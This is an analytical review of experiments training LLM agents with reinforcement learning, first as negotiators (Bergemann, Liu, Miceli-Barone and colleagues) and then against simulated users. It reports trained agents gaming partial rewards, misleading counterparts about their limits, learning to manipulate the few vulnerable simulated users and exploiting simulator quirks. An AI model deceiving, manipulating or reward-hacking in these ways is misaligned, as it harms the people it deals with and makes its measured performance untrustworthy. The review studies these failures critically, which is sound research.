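Besides running a tournament of existing models, Bergemann and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The agents bargained for up to ten rounds over real listings from Craigslist and Amazon. On each turn, an agent could reason privately and then make up to three tool calls, such as making an offer, accepting one, sending a message or quitting. In about 65% of cases, some price would benefit both parties. The prompt gave each agent its limit and the formula for its gain, and it forbade deals at a loss. The prompt therefore described the intended task, but the reward covered only part of it.

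Training had two stages. In the imitation stage, the models learned to reproduce transcripts of another model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. In the reinforcement stage they bargained against GPT-4.1, as buyer or seller at random, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each case. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{parsing}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{consistency}} + R_{\text{surplus}}$$

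Parsing is the share of the agent's messages that contain a valid tool call, and execution is the share of those calls that run without error. Consistency starts at 1 and loses half a point if the agent accepts an offer worse than one it had already refused, and half a point if it proposes terms worse than ones the opponent had already refused. The last term is the agent's share of the surplus, or 0 if there is no deal or the agent closes one at a loss.

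Suppose a seller can't go below 110 and the buyer can't go above 100. A seller that formats everything correctly, bargains consistently and walks away scores 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. A seller that formats and bargains the same way but accepts 95 also scores 1.5, even though it loses its principal 15.

Bergemann and colleagues tested each version of the models on 400 cases in which no mutually beneficial deal existed, against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, an opponent the models had not met in training. The sellers accepted losing deals at these rates:

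| Seller | Opponent | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| 8B | o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |
| 14B | GPT-4.1 | 0.00% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| 14B | o3-mini | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.00% |

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the 8B seller's losing deals to the reward. Closing a deal can earn something and walking away never does, so reinforcement teaches the model to close. The reward doesn't distinguish a sensible exit from a losing deal, so the seller starts closing losing deals too.

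The tie at 1.5 can't produce this by itself, since a group whose attempts all score the same provides no training signal in GRPO, so the pressure must come from other cases. When a seller with a limit of 60 faces a buyer with a limit of 100, selling at 61 scores 1.525, barely more than walking away. But if the seller walks away in seven attempts and sells at 61 in one, GRPO's rescaling gives the sale an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a sale at 99 would get. A model trained on many such groups could well learn to accept any offer, even in cases where it loses money.

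Failed attempts are a second possible route. A negotiation that exceeds the model's context limit scores 0. The training code cancels the update from that attempt, but its zero still enters the group's average. With seven attempts at 1.5 and one at 0, each of the seven gets an advantage of about +0.38, whether it walked away or sold at a loss. About 3.2% of negotiations exceeded the limit early in training, so if these overflows were spread evenly, nearly a quarter of groups would contain one. The appendix calls the effect negligible because zero is close to the group's average, but that is hard to reconcile with a reward whose format terms alone are worth up to 1.0.

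The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The 14B seller trained on the same reward and almost never sold at a loss. Its base model hardly ever did so either, which suggests that the reward let an old habit return in the 8B model rather than creating a new one. The two runs also differed in that the 14B run updated only a small set of added weights and used a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Sales at a loss are also fairly common without this reward. In the tournament, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of hopeless cases when the buyer was o3.

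Against o3-mini, the 8B seller made 16 losing deals before training, 1 after imitation and 26 after reinforcement. The rise from 1 to 26 is far too large to be chance. The rise from 16 to 26 is only about 1.6 standard errors if the negotiations are independent, so the claim that reinforcement left the model worse than it began is weak. The paper also says the rate of losing deals fell from over 30% to under 5% between steps 20 and 40, which is puzzling because no version of the model exceeded 1.25% after imitation, when reinforcement began. The direct test would be to repeat the run with a penalty for losing deals, which Bergemann and colleagues propose as future work.

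### Whether more deals made up for worse terms

Loss-making deals are a small part of the results, and the larger change was in cases where a good deal existed. Imitation training roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most conditions, but the models usually closed fewer deals. The 14B seller went from closing 97% of deals with GPT-4.1 to 49%. Reinforcement learning then raised the closing rate again but reduced the models' share, and Bergemann and colleagues describe the two stages as having opposite effects.

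A principal would care about the product of the two figures. An agent that closes half its deals and takes 60% of the surplus in each brings home 30% of what was available, while one that closes every deal at 40% brings home 40%. Multiplying the published deal rates by the published shares gives the percentage of all available surplus that each agent captured:

| Agent | Opponent | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
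|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 15.7 | 35.2 | 14.2 |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 7.4 | 28.6 | 8.1 |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 26.0 | 42.5 | 24.8 |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 17.4 | 36.6 | 17.9 |
| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 22.7 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 12.3 | 23.7 | 12.2 |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 38.3 | 28.6 | 39.8 |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 31.4 | 25.0 | 36.1 |

(For the 8B base buyer, the paper's text gives lower deal rates than its table of results. The figures here use the table, which agrees with the changes that the text reports.)

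Reinforcement learning raised the product of deal rate and surplus share for the 14B seller and lowered it for every other trained agent. This counts against the idea that the models were pursuing their reward, because the product is very nearly the average of the reward's surplus term. If closing deals on poor terms had been a way to score higher, the product should have risen. For the 8B buyer facing GPT-4.1, the deal rate fell from 86% to 70% along with the share, so that model did not learn to close more deals either.

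During training, each model played both roles against GPT-4.1, so the relevant figure is the average over the two roles. For the 14B model, this average was 30.4 after imitation and still 30.4 after reinforcement, because its losses as a buyer cancelled its gains as a seller. One untested explanation is that the model, which used a single set of weights for both roles, learned to be accommodating because this helped it when selling, and then could not stop when buying.

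The 8B model's average profit for its principal fell from 38.9 to 19.5. Since about 65% of training cases had a surplus to divide, this would lower the total reward by roughly 0.13. Gains in the other three reward terms could have made up for this. For example, a rise in consistency from 0.75 to 1.00 would add 0.125. If such gains offset the loss, the model gave up half its principal's profit to score higher on the other terms, which would be a clear case of reward hacking through partial reward. Otherwise, training went badly and the total reward fell. Separate curves for the four terms would show which happened, but Bergemann and colleagues report only outcomes after training.

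The 8B model's results also point towards bad training. After reinforcement, it was within about three points of its base version on every deal rate and share. The penalty for moving away from the starting point can't explain this return, because it pulled the model towards the imitation model. A bias towards closing deals wouldn't predict a result so close to the base version either. The model also lost a skill it had learned from imitation. The 8B base buyer took only 1.8% of the surplus from o3-mini on the items it valued least, where there is little room to bargain. After imitation it took 31.5%, but after reinforcement the gap between cheap and expensive items reopened.

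The results therefore need different labels. The 14B seller shifted to more deals at a lower share, a trade-off that the reward encouraged and that left its principal better off. The reward did not encourage the 14B buyer's loss, because the surplus term values a deal exactly as the buyer's principal would. The 8B seller's losing deals harmed its principal under any interpretation. But each scored no more than walking away would have, so they count as reward hacking only if the habit behind them raised the score in other cases, and the table shows no sign of this. They are better described as an error that the checker failed to discourage.

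The analysis so far takes one party's side. A marketplace operator would want every worthwhile deal to close and might not care how the parties split the surplus. After imitation training, the 14B seller lost half of the possible gains from trade with GPT-4.1. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99% of those deals. The stage that cut the 14B buyer's profit by a third also raised its deal rate from 72% to 96%, a large improvement for the operator.

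### A penalty for overpaying

The penalty missing from that reward appears in work by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a buyer, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, against a seller played by an untrained copy of the same model. There was no imitation stage. For a buyer with budget B, a seller with cost C and a final price P, the reward is

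$$R = \frac{B - P}{|B - C|}$$

with values limited to between −1 and 1. If the budget is 100 and the cost 60, buying at 80 earns 0.5. No deal earns 0. If the cost is 110, any purchase is at least 10 over budget and earns −1. Merely offering more than the budget, or breaking the format, ends the negotiation with −1. Walking away from a hopeless case is now strictly better than losing money, and correct formatting earns nothing by itself.

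The environment also intercepts any turn in which the model playing the seller tries to sell below cost. Without this rule, the buyer could have earned high rewards by finding phrases that make the simulated seller accept a price below cost, and those phrases might not work on anyone else.

The buyer trained for 60 rounds of updates, with 512 negotiations in each. At first it learned to open with very low offers. Between about the 12th and 20th updates, its offers became so low that sellers refused to deal. It then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. Later it lowered them again while conversations grew longer, and this time the deal rate stayed near 90%. Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. That explanation fits the pattern, but their evidence is longer conversations and sample transcripts, with no experiment separating the effect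 of the words from the effect of the prices.

The buyer's average reward on 128 products held out from training rose from 0.01 to 0.77. The best existing model tested, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning, scored 0.40. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal rose from 73% to 92%, and the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 24% to 84%. The buyer exceeded its budget in 0.1% of negotiations, down from 10.4%. Training made the buyer better at its stated job, and none of these measures shows drift.

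Some of the success might have come from quirks of the simulated seller. When GPT-5.4 played the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.41. But GPT-5.4's reward as a buyer fell by a similar proportion, to 0.18, so the tougher seller probably explains most of the drop. The trained buyer still earned 0.12 against a seller told to refuse almost every offer, while GPT-5.4 earned nothing.

The comparison shows that reinforcement learning can improve a negotiator when the reward penalizes losses. It does not show how much of the improvement is due to the penalty, because the model was also larger, played only one role and was trained without imitation. In addition, sellers made most of the losing deals in Bergemann and colleagues' experiment, and buyers rarely overpaid at any stage.

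The reward also left out the seller, except to protect it from outright losses. Based on the published figures, the untrained pair realised about 73% of the possible gains from trade, with 56 percentage points going to the seller. After training, the pair realised 92%, with 15 points going to the seller. Both the total and the buyer's part grew, so the seller's loss does not show up in either. Against the GPT-5.4 seller, the total fell. The trained buyer did better for itself, but it closed only 75% of possible deals, whereas GPT-5.4 as buyer closed 91%, so more worthwhile trades failed.

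The experiment did not measure honesty, but one published transcript gives reason to question the trained buyer's. The buyer had $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and then paid its full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10, moved to $25, then offered $30 and told the seller it could go no higher, although it had another $26 to spend. The seller accepted, and the reward for that deal comes to 0.79.

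### Profit and judged honesty

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) of the University of Edinburgh measured honesty directly. In each round, a buyer and a seller each submitted a price and a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's limit always exceeded the seller's, so a deal that benefited both was always possible. The researchers varied whether an agent knew the other's exact limit or only the range it came from.

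A language-model judge, GPT-5.2, rated the honesty of any agent whose limit was hidden from the other agent. A score of 0 means the agent lied outright about its limit, 1 means it made misleading claims that stopped short of a lie, 2 means it kept quiet about unhelpful facts, 3 means it was mostly open, and 4 means it helped the other side even to its own disadvantage. The judge saw the public messages and both true limits, but not the agents' private notes on strategy.

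Five untrained models were already fairly dishonest. When one party knew both limits, that party's average honesty score was between 1.01 and 1.26. Its dishonesty gained it little, since the buyer still took between 58% and 70% of the surplus when only the seller knew both limits. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed party opened with a more extreme offer and the informed party moved towards it.

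They then trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, on profit alone. The reward was the agent's share of the surplus, or 0 without a deal, with no term for honesty or lying. Each update used 64 cases with 16 attempts at each. Before computing advantages, the researchers replaced the rewards in each group with their ranks so that a single extreme result could not dominate. They tried both GRPO and CISPO, a related method that limits the weight of an update without discarding any updates. In the main runs, they trained only one party, which knew the other's limit and bargained against a fixed copy of the untrained model.

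The table compares each trained agent with the untrained model under the same conditions. Price and profit are fractions of the surplus, and a positive price change favours the seller.

| Trained agent | Method | Change in price | Change in own profit | Change in own honesty (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
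| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

With limits of 60 and 100, training the buyer lowered the typical price by about 18, and training the seller raised it by 14 to 19. The trained sellers also closed fewer deals, with their deal rate falling by 13 percentage points under GRPO and 28 under CISPO.

The seller's profit figures are reliable for the direction of each change but not for its exact size. Every deal realises the whole surplus, so the changes in the two parties' profits should add up to the change in the deal rate. With CISPO, the seller gained 0.18 and the buyer lost 0.66, a combined loss of 0.48, but the deal rate fell by only 0.28.

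The honesty scores also measure something a little different from lying. When only the buyer was trained, the seller's judged honesty also fell by about 0.1 in some conditions, although its weights had not changed. The seller may say different things to a more aggressive buyer, or the judge may rate a tense negotiation more harshly. The buyer's score fell about three times as much, so these effects can't explain its whole drop.

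One published example suggests that some of the measured dishonesty may be aggressive pricing. A seller of salt with a limit of $4.52 faced a buyer with a limit of $6.17. Before training, the seller asked for $5.50 in bland language about a fair price, and the judge gave it a 2. After both roles had trained together, the seller's opening message was almost as bland, but the asking price was $7.00. The two settled at $6.50 in the next round, and the judge gave the seller a 0, the score reserved for an outright lie about its limit, although the opening message did not mention that limit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues themselves attribute the failure more to the offers than to the language.

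### When deception counts as reward hacking

When an agent trained to earn a profit does so by misleading the other side, whether the deception is reward hacking depends on whom the agent is meant to serve and what they want. If a selling agent serves only its owner, who wants money by any means, a profitable lie advances the intended task. The lie is then a harmful result of a narrow goal, but it isn't reward hacking. If the owner also expects honest dealing, which the reward doesn't measure, the same lie is reward hacking. An agent that brokers an agreement between a hospital's nurses and its billing office serves both, so misleading either one directly harms the task.

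The Edinburgh experiments supply some evidence that an agent can gain nearly as much profit with less dishonesty, which somewhat weakens the first view. When the researchers trained the buyer with CISPO but didn't convert rewards to ranks, its profit rose by 0.33, compared with 0.37 with ranks, and its honesty fell by 0.18 instead of 0.36. With GRPO, the same change reduced the honesty loss only slightly, from 0.35 to 0.30, so it isn't a dependable remedy. The way the rewards were processed, which has no bearing on what the owner wants, still affected how deceptive the agent became.

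Even an owner who cares only about money has a reason to distrust the CISPO seller. Its average price was 1.025 on a scale where 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's. With limits of 60 and 100, that is a price of 101, slightly more than the item was worth to the buyer. According to its prompt, the buyer could always buy elsewhere at its limit, so a competent buyer would have refused to pay more. This buyer, a small model with its reasoning switched off, often accepted.

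The three rewards treat that outcome differently. In the table below, the composite reward is the one from Bergemann and colleagues with perfect format and consistency, the penalised reward is the one from Liu and colleagues, and plain profit is the Edinburgh reward:

| What the trained agent does | Composite | Penalised | Plain profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks away | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts a deal at a loss to itself | 1.5 | below 0, at worst −1 | below 0 |
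| Splits the surplus evenly | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gets the other side to accept a loss | at most 2.5 | blocked by the program | above 1 |

A reward based on plain profit is highest when the seller exploits a buyer that has lost track of its own limit. The owner wants profit from real customers, and profit from a confused simulated buyer is only a proxy for that. To the extent that the seller learned to rely on the buyer's confusion, it hacked its reward even by the standard of an owner who doesn't mind lies. Testing the seller on stronger buyers would show how much it relied on that confusion. The other two experiments tested their agents on unfamiliar opponents, but the Edinburgh comparisons kept the same base model in the buyer's role.

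### Training both sides at once

A completed deal is shared work because it requires both parties, but each agent's reward counts only its own part of the result. Suppose a buyer and a seller close 90% of their deals and split a surplus of 1 evenly in each, so that each averages 0.45. If the seller then bargains more aggressively and takes 70% of the surplus, but the deal rate drops to 75%, its average rises to about 0.53. The buyer's average falls to about 0.23, and the total falls from 0.90 to 0.75. The seller gains because its larger share of the completed deals outweighs its losses from the additional failed ones.

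Training one model to play both buyer and seller did not lead to an even split when Miceli-Barone and colleagues tried it, even though such a model would lose as a buyer from what it did as a seller. Both roles shared a single set of added weights. The model learned to push prices down as a buyer and up as a seller, and the upward push was stronger. When it bargained with itself, prices generally moved in the seller's favour and fewer deals closed.

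This is less surprising given how the updates work. For each case, the code scored the model in one role and compared 16 attempts in that role with one another, ignoring the opponent's losses. An attempt in which the seller got a higher price received a positive advantage, even though the buyer, which used the same weights, lost money. Those losses could affect training only through other cases, by making the buyer tougher, and a tougher buyer also closes fewer deals.

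In the condition where only the buyer knew both limits, CISPO training with shared weights raised the seller's profit by 0.15 and lowered the buyer's by 0.22. Although both roles were trained to earn more, together they realised 83% of the possible surplus, down from 90% before training. The paper's main text gives a loss of up to 0.14 for this kind of training, but in the appendix that figure is for the trained model selling to an untrained buyer, and the loss for the model bargaining with itself is 0.08. These losses are modest and come from a single small model bargaining over groceries.

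Honesty fell mainly in the seller. When neither party knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score dropped by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's score barely changed with GRPO and fell by 0.12 with CISPO. The judge also rated the buyer as having become more trusting of the seller's claims, by about 0.15 on a similar scale from 0 to 4.

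## Experiments on agents trained to question simulated users

An agent that gathers requirements needs someone to answer its questions. Reinforcement learning takes more conversations than any employer could staff with people, so a language model plays the user. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents for 1,000 updates, with 64 tasks in each update and eight attempts at each task, for a total of about 512,000 conversations of up to 50 turns.

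A simulated user has weaknesses that a person doesn't. Its instructions usually contain everything the agent is supposed to find out, so the agent only has to find a phrasing that gets it to reveal the information. The agent can also question it indefinitely, and it keeps no memory of earlier interviews, so a phrasing that works once will probably keep working. If one model plays all three hospital departments, a trick that works on one is likely to work on the others.

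### Training on approval

In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models with simulated users' approval as the reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ICLR 2025). The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. A check of average behaviour could easily miss this, since almost every conversation would look fine.

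The experimenters deliberately made some users vulnerable, so the result shows that agents can learn to find such a weakness through training, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is among people. With several stakeholders, the equivalent would be an agent that interviews the nurses thoroughly and flatters whichever department signs most readily. Agents can also learn milder ways to please users. One medical interviewer, for example, learned to express empty empathy during training.

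Later experiments took approval out of the reward, but this did not remove the problems with the simulator.

### A more predictable customer

The agents that Zeng and colleagues trained serve one simulated customer at a time by changing records in a database, for example to book a business trip under a company's expense rules. Each task comes with a target, which is a copy of the database as it should look at the end. The distance between two database states is

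$$\text{DIFF}(s_a, s_b) = \sum_{T} \left|\,\text{rows}(T, s_a)\,\triangle\,\text{rows}(T, s_b)\,\right|$$

that is, the number of rows, across all tables T, that appear in one state but not in the other. The comparison ignores incidental values such as timestamps. The agent succeeds only if the distance between its final database and the target is zero. If it books the right flight and forgets the hotel, it fails, however satisfied the customer sounds.

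Flattery can't change the result of this check, and rules inside the database block actions that break company policy. In the main training recipe, a step that moves the database away from the target or breaks a rule lowers the advantage for that turn, but a step toward the target earns no bonus. The simulated customer is the weaker part of the design. A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, plays it from a written description of what the customer wants.

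Zeng and colleagues tested how much the simulated customer mattered by varying its temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At 0.1 a model nearly always picks the most likely word, while at 1.0 its replies vary much more. They trained two agents from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with the customer at 0.1 and the other with it at 1.0. They then tested both agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, and again with GPT-4.1, which had not been used in training.

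The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards in training, and sooner. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high throughout. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its score on retail tasks peaked around updates 600 to 700 and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customer earned less in training, but its scores with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

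The higher training reward is weak evidence of drift by itself, because a predictable customer is easier to serve. The falling score in the held-out test with GPT-4.1 is better evidence. If the agent had only stopped learning generally useful habits, that score would have levelled off. The decline suggests that, later in training, the agent lost habits that worked with both customers and picked up ones that worked only with DeepSeek-V3.2. But the evidence consists of curves for one agent per setting, so it isn't clear how much the result would vary across repeated runs.

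Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the agent found phrasings that made the simulator give extra hints or more favourable replies, but they show no transcripts of this. The agent might instead have adapted to, for example, the order in which DeepSeek-V3.2 tends to give details. That would be overfitting (learning the quirks of the training material instead of the skill) rather than reward hacking. The curves are consistent with both explanations, but counting how often the customer volunteers information over the course of training might distinguish them.

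The experiment also affects how to read the paper's main result. After the full training, which used the more varied customer, the 32-billion-parameter agent completed 79.5% of the tasks in τ²-Bench, a public test of customer-service agents, compared with 40.7% for the untrained model. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the training and this test. In the temperature comparison, testing with DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't reveal that an agent was getting worse at serving GPT-4.1. The fully trained agent may well perform similarly with other customers, but a test with the training simulator can't establish that.

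### Assistants that people tried

GPT-4.1 is itself a simulator, so its scores don't show how the agents would perform with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this with 283 participants in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained every assistant from the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using GRPO on conversations of up to five turns with one simulated user, and varied only the model that played the user. Two language-model judges scored each conversation, and the average of their scores was the reward. Unlike the assistant, the judges could see the user's goal.

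The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model instructed to act as a human user. The most realistic was the same model further trained on messages that real people had sent to OpenAI's chat models. Each participant worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement for at least five turns. On every turn, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked the better one.

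The table gives the judges' scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and the share of choices in which each trained assistant beat the untrained one.

| Assistant | Judges' score with role-playing user | Judges' score with realistic user | People's choices won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with realistic user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

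Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people were about as likely to choose the untrained assistant. The 95% confidence interval for how often they chose the trained one is 46.5% to 54.9%, so a small benefit is possible, but not one that matches the rise in the training score. People chose the assistant trained with the realistic user over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the other trained assistant 57.3% of the time. Both margins are modest but statistically reliable.

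The first assistant more likely lacked practice with difficult users than learned to exploit the role-playing user. The role-playing user was cooperative and clear, so the assistant never learned to handle people who withhold information or express themselves badly. Suh and colleagues' results fit this explanation: the gap between assistants widened in later turns when the user was realistic, but stayed flat when the user was role-playing. If the first assistant had learned tricks that worked on the role-playing user, it should have scored higher with that user than an assistant that had never trained with it, but the first column shows scores of 88.5 and 88.7 for the two. Scores that high may be close to the judges' ceiling, which could hide a small advantage.

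The judges may also be part of the problem. Even with the realistic user, the role-play-trained assistant scored 12 points above the untrained one, but the participants saw no improvement. The comparison is loose because the conversations covered different tasks, but it suggests that a better simulator doesn't fix a reward that measures the wrong thing.

Suh and colleagues also tried simpler ways of making the role-playing user realistic. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, where assistants continue real conversations and separate judges score their replies against a checklist. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one in 55.4% of cases. Opening each training conversation with a real person's message raised this to 59.9%, and adding varied personalities, such as an impatient user, raised it to 61.3%. The assistant trained with the realistic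 user beat the untrained one in 68.4% of cases.

Using a larger model to role-play the user made no significant difference. Among simulators trained on real user messages, the largest, with 32 billion parameters, did help, and the assistant trained with it had a win rate of 75.0%. A stronger model may role-play more fluently without behaving more like a user, unless it has been trained on users' messages.

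The effect of the simulated user also depended on the task. Training with the realistic user instead of the role-playing one made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The largest gap was in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the realistic user met 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist. Specifying software is probably closer to creative writing, because what counts as a good result depends on what the other person wants.

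### A simulator that transferred well

Simulators without human training data don't always fail. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to ask questions before writing a description for an image generator. They broke a detailed description of an image into separate details and withheld some of them. One model turned the remaining details into an ordinary request. Another played the user; it could see the full description but was told to answer only what it was asked.

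The reward depends on the withheld details, the set H. Each detail i has an importance weight w_i, and a judge marks χ_i as 1 if the assistant's final description y contains it and 0 otherwise:

$$u_{\text{rec}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i \in H} w_i\,\chi_i(y)}{\sum_{i \in H} w_i}$$

If the withheld details have weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the assistant recovers the first and last, it earns 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

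In a preregistered study, 76 people tried to match reference images in 456 sessions with either the trained assistant or the original model. They got significantly closer matches with the trained assistant, after significantly fewer questions and in less time. The skill the model learned from simulated users therefore carried over to real ones.

The difference from the study by Suh and colleagues might come from the reward, which counts recovered facts, whereas theirs used judges' opinions of quality. The strict simulator might also have helped, because it answers only specific questions, so an assistant can't do well by asking vague ones. The tasks also differ, since someone looking at a reference image can say what colour the car is, but a nurse may have no settled view about who should overrule a bed assignment. No experiment has separated these factors.

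The reward has gaps that a stronger optimiser could exploit. It is based on the assumption that the assistant preserves the details in the original request, so it deducts nothing if they are lost. It also doesn't penalise additions, so a description with many plausible details could recover some withheld ones by luck. The closer matches in the human study suggest that these gaps did little harm in practice.

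### Simulators as test users

Studies with people are expensive, so many teams also test their agents on simulated users. The results can be misleading even when the agent was never trained on a simulator. *MIMESIS* tested the same agent, GPT-5.5, with real and simulated users on an earlier version of the customer-service test. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% with three leading commercial models in the user's place. Two smaller open models without special training as users instead lowered its success rate by about 15 points.

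A simulator that makes the task 20 points easier gives the agent little incentive to learn to handle confusion or missing information. To test the effect on training, the researchers trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with their own 9-billion-parameter simulator, which had been trained on human conversations and had practised awkward behaviour such as changing its requirements. Each training conversation had one simulated user. They then tested both agents in eight task environments with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with.

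The agent trained with the purpose-built simulator did better with all nine test users, averaging 29.54 points against 26.10. The smallest gain was 1.46 points, with Claude Opus 5 as the user, and the largest was 4.55, with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Because the agent did better with every test user, a quirk of any one of them is unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers tested the agents only on simulators, which may share habits that people lack, so this is weaker evidence than a study with human participants.

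Training with a poor simulator can even leave an agent worse than it was before training. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to edit documents and solve mathematics problems in conversation with one simulated user. For editing, the reward was BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of the final document matches a target text, and the simulator could see that text. Wang and colleagues report that simulators guided only by instructions tend to accept wrong answers and reveal the right ones early.

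| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Length on editing task (thousand tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% | 2.47 |
| With user following instructions only | 26.1 | 89.3% | 4.00 |
| With user after further training | 34.6 | 91.5% | 2.27 |

Training with the instruction-only user cut the editing score by six points and made the output about 60% longer. Reward hacking could explain this. For example, if the simulator recites parts of the target text, the agent can earn a high reward by copying them without learning to find out what the user wants. Wang and colleagues believe that the agent exploited the simulator, but their main results don't measure leaks or undeserved approval over training. The six-point drop is well outside the variation between their three runs. Training with the better simulator raised the score by 2.4 points over no training, with standard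 deviations of 1.0 and 1.5, so that advantage is much less certain.

Wang and colleagues describe the further training as aligning the simulator with human behaviour, but the conversations used in it came from a larger language model, Qwen3-235B. The result shows that replacing one simulated user with another can reverse the effect of training, without showing that the replacement resembles people.

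Their paper also offers a theory of how simulator errors build up. Let δ_i measure how far the simulator's reply at turn i differs, on average, from a real user's reply in the same situation. If no single turn can earn more than R_max, then the gap between an agent's expected total reward in simulation and in reality satisfies

$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

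for a conversation of H turns. An early error counts most because it affects every later turn. If all the errors equal δ, the sum is δH(H+1)/2, which is 15δ for five turns and 210δ for 20.

The actual gap may be smaller than this limit, which assumes that every turn can earn a reward. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the reward came only at the end. The same reasoning then gives a limit that grows in proportion to the number of turns, because the accumulated difference counts only once. A long interview with a poor simulator is still riskier than a short one, but the quadratic growth does not apply to an agent rewarded only for the final specification.

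### Interviews with hidden requirements

ReqElicitGym, the test by Jin and colleagues, is closer to requirements work than customer service, writing or image descriptions are. Each of its 101 scenarios begins with a short request for a website, such as one for searching stocks and generating reports. Each also has about six hidden requirements covering how people will use the site, what it should contain and how it should look. A single simulated user knows all the requirements but reveals each one only when the interviewer asks about it.

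A judge controls what the simulated user reveals. It decides whether each question concerns a requirement that is still hidden. If so, it passes that requirement to the user, who states it in a sentence or two. Otherwise, the user politely replies that it doesn't matter. The interview ends when the agent stops asking or reaches 20 turns. The judge makes generic questions less of a danger than they would be if the user alone decided what to disclose. However, an agent could learn to exploit the judge by packing many topics into each question, which would make a match with some hidden requirement more likely.

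Jin and colleagues tested the simulated user by giving it the interviewers' words from the 33 real interviews they also used to test the judge. The interviews were about software for a hair salon and a chain of ski resorts. The simulated and real replies agreed substantially on when to reveal a requirement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73. In 8% of the relevant cases, the simulated user revealed something the real person had withheld, and in 13% it withheld something the person had revealed.

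However, the comparison makes the simulator look better than it is, because it received human annotations of whether each question was relevant, which settled much of the decision about whether to reveal information. As with the judge, agreement on ordinary interviews is also weak evidence about an agent that has trained on the test.

Of the seven untrained models in the study, only DeepSeek-V3.2 found more than a fifth of the hidden requirements. Asking more questions did not reliably uncover more requirements. GPT-5.2 asked almost 20 questions per interview, nearly the maximum, and found 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 asked about six and found 8%.

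Jin and colleagues propose training interviewers with reinforcement learning on their measures. One is coverage, the share of hidden requirements found. Another is the share of questions that reveal something. The last, which they call TKQR, rewards finding requirements early:

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here n is the number of questions asked, K is the number of hidden requirements, and h_i is 1 if question i uncovers a requirement and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the best possible result for an interview of that length, so a short interview is judged against a lower standard.

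In a scenario with six hidden requirements, one agent might ask a single useful question and stop. Another might ask 12 questions and find all six requirements, one with each odd-numbered question.

| Agent | Coverage | Useful questions | TKQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twelve questions | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The agent that missed five of the six requirements scores higher than the thorough agent on two of the three measures. If the reward were the average of all three, the thorough agent would lead by only 0.78 to 0.72. An agent that couldn't yet find all six requirements would often get a higher reward by stopping early.

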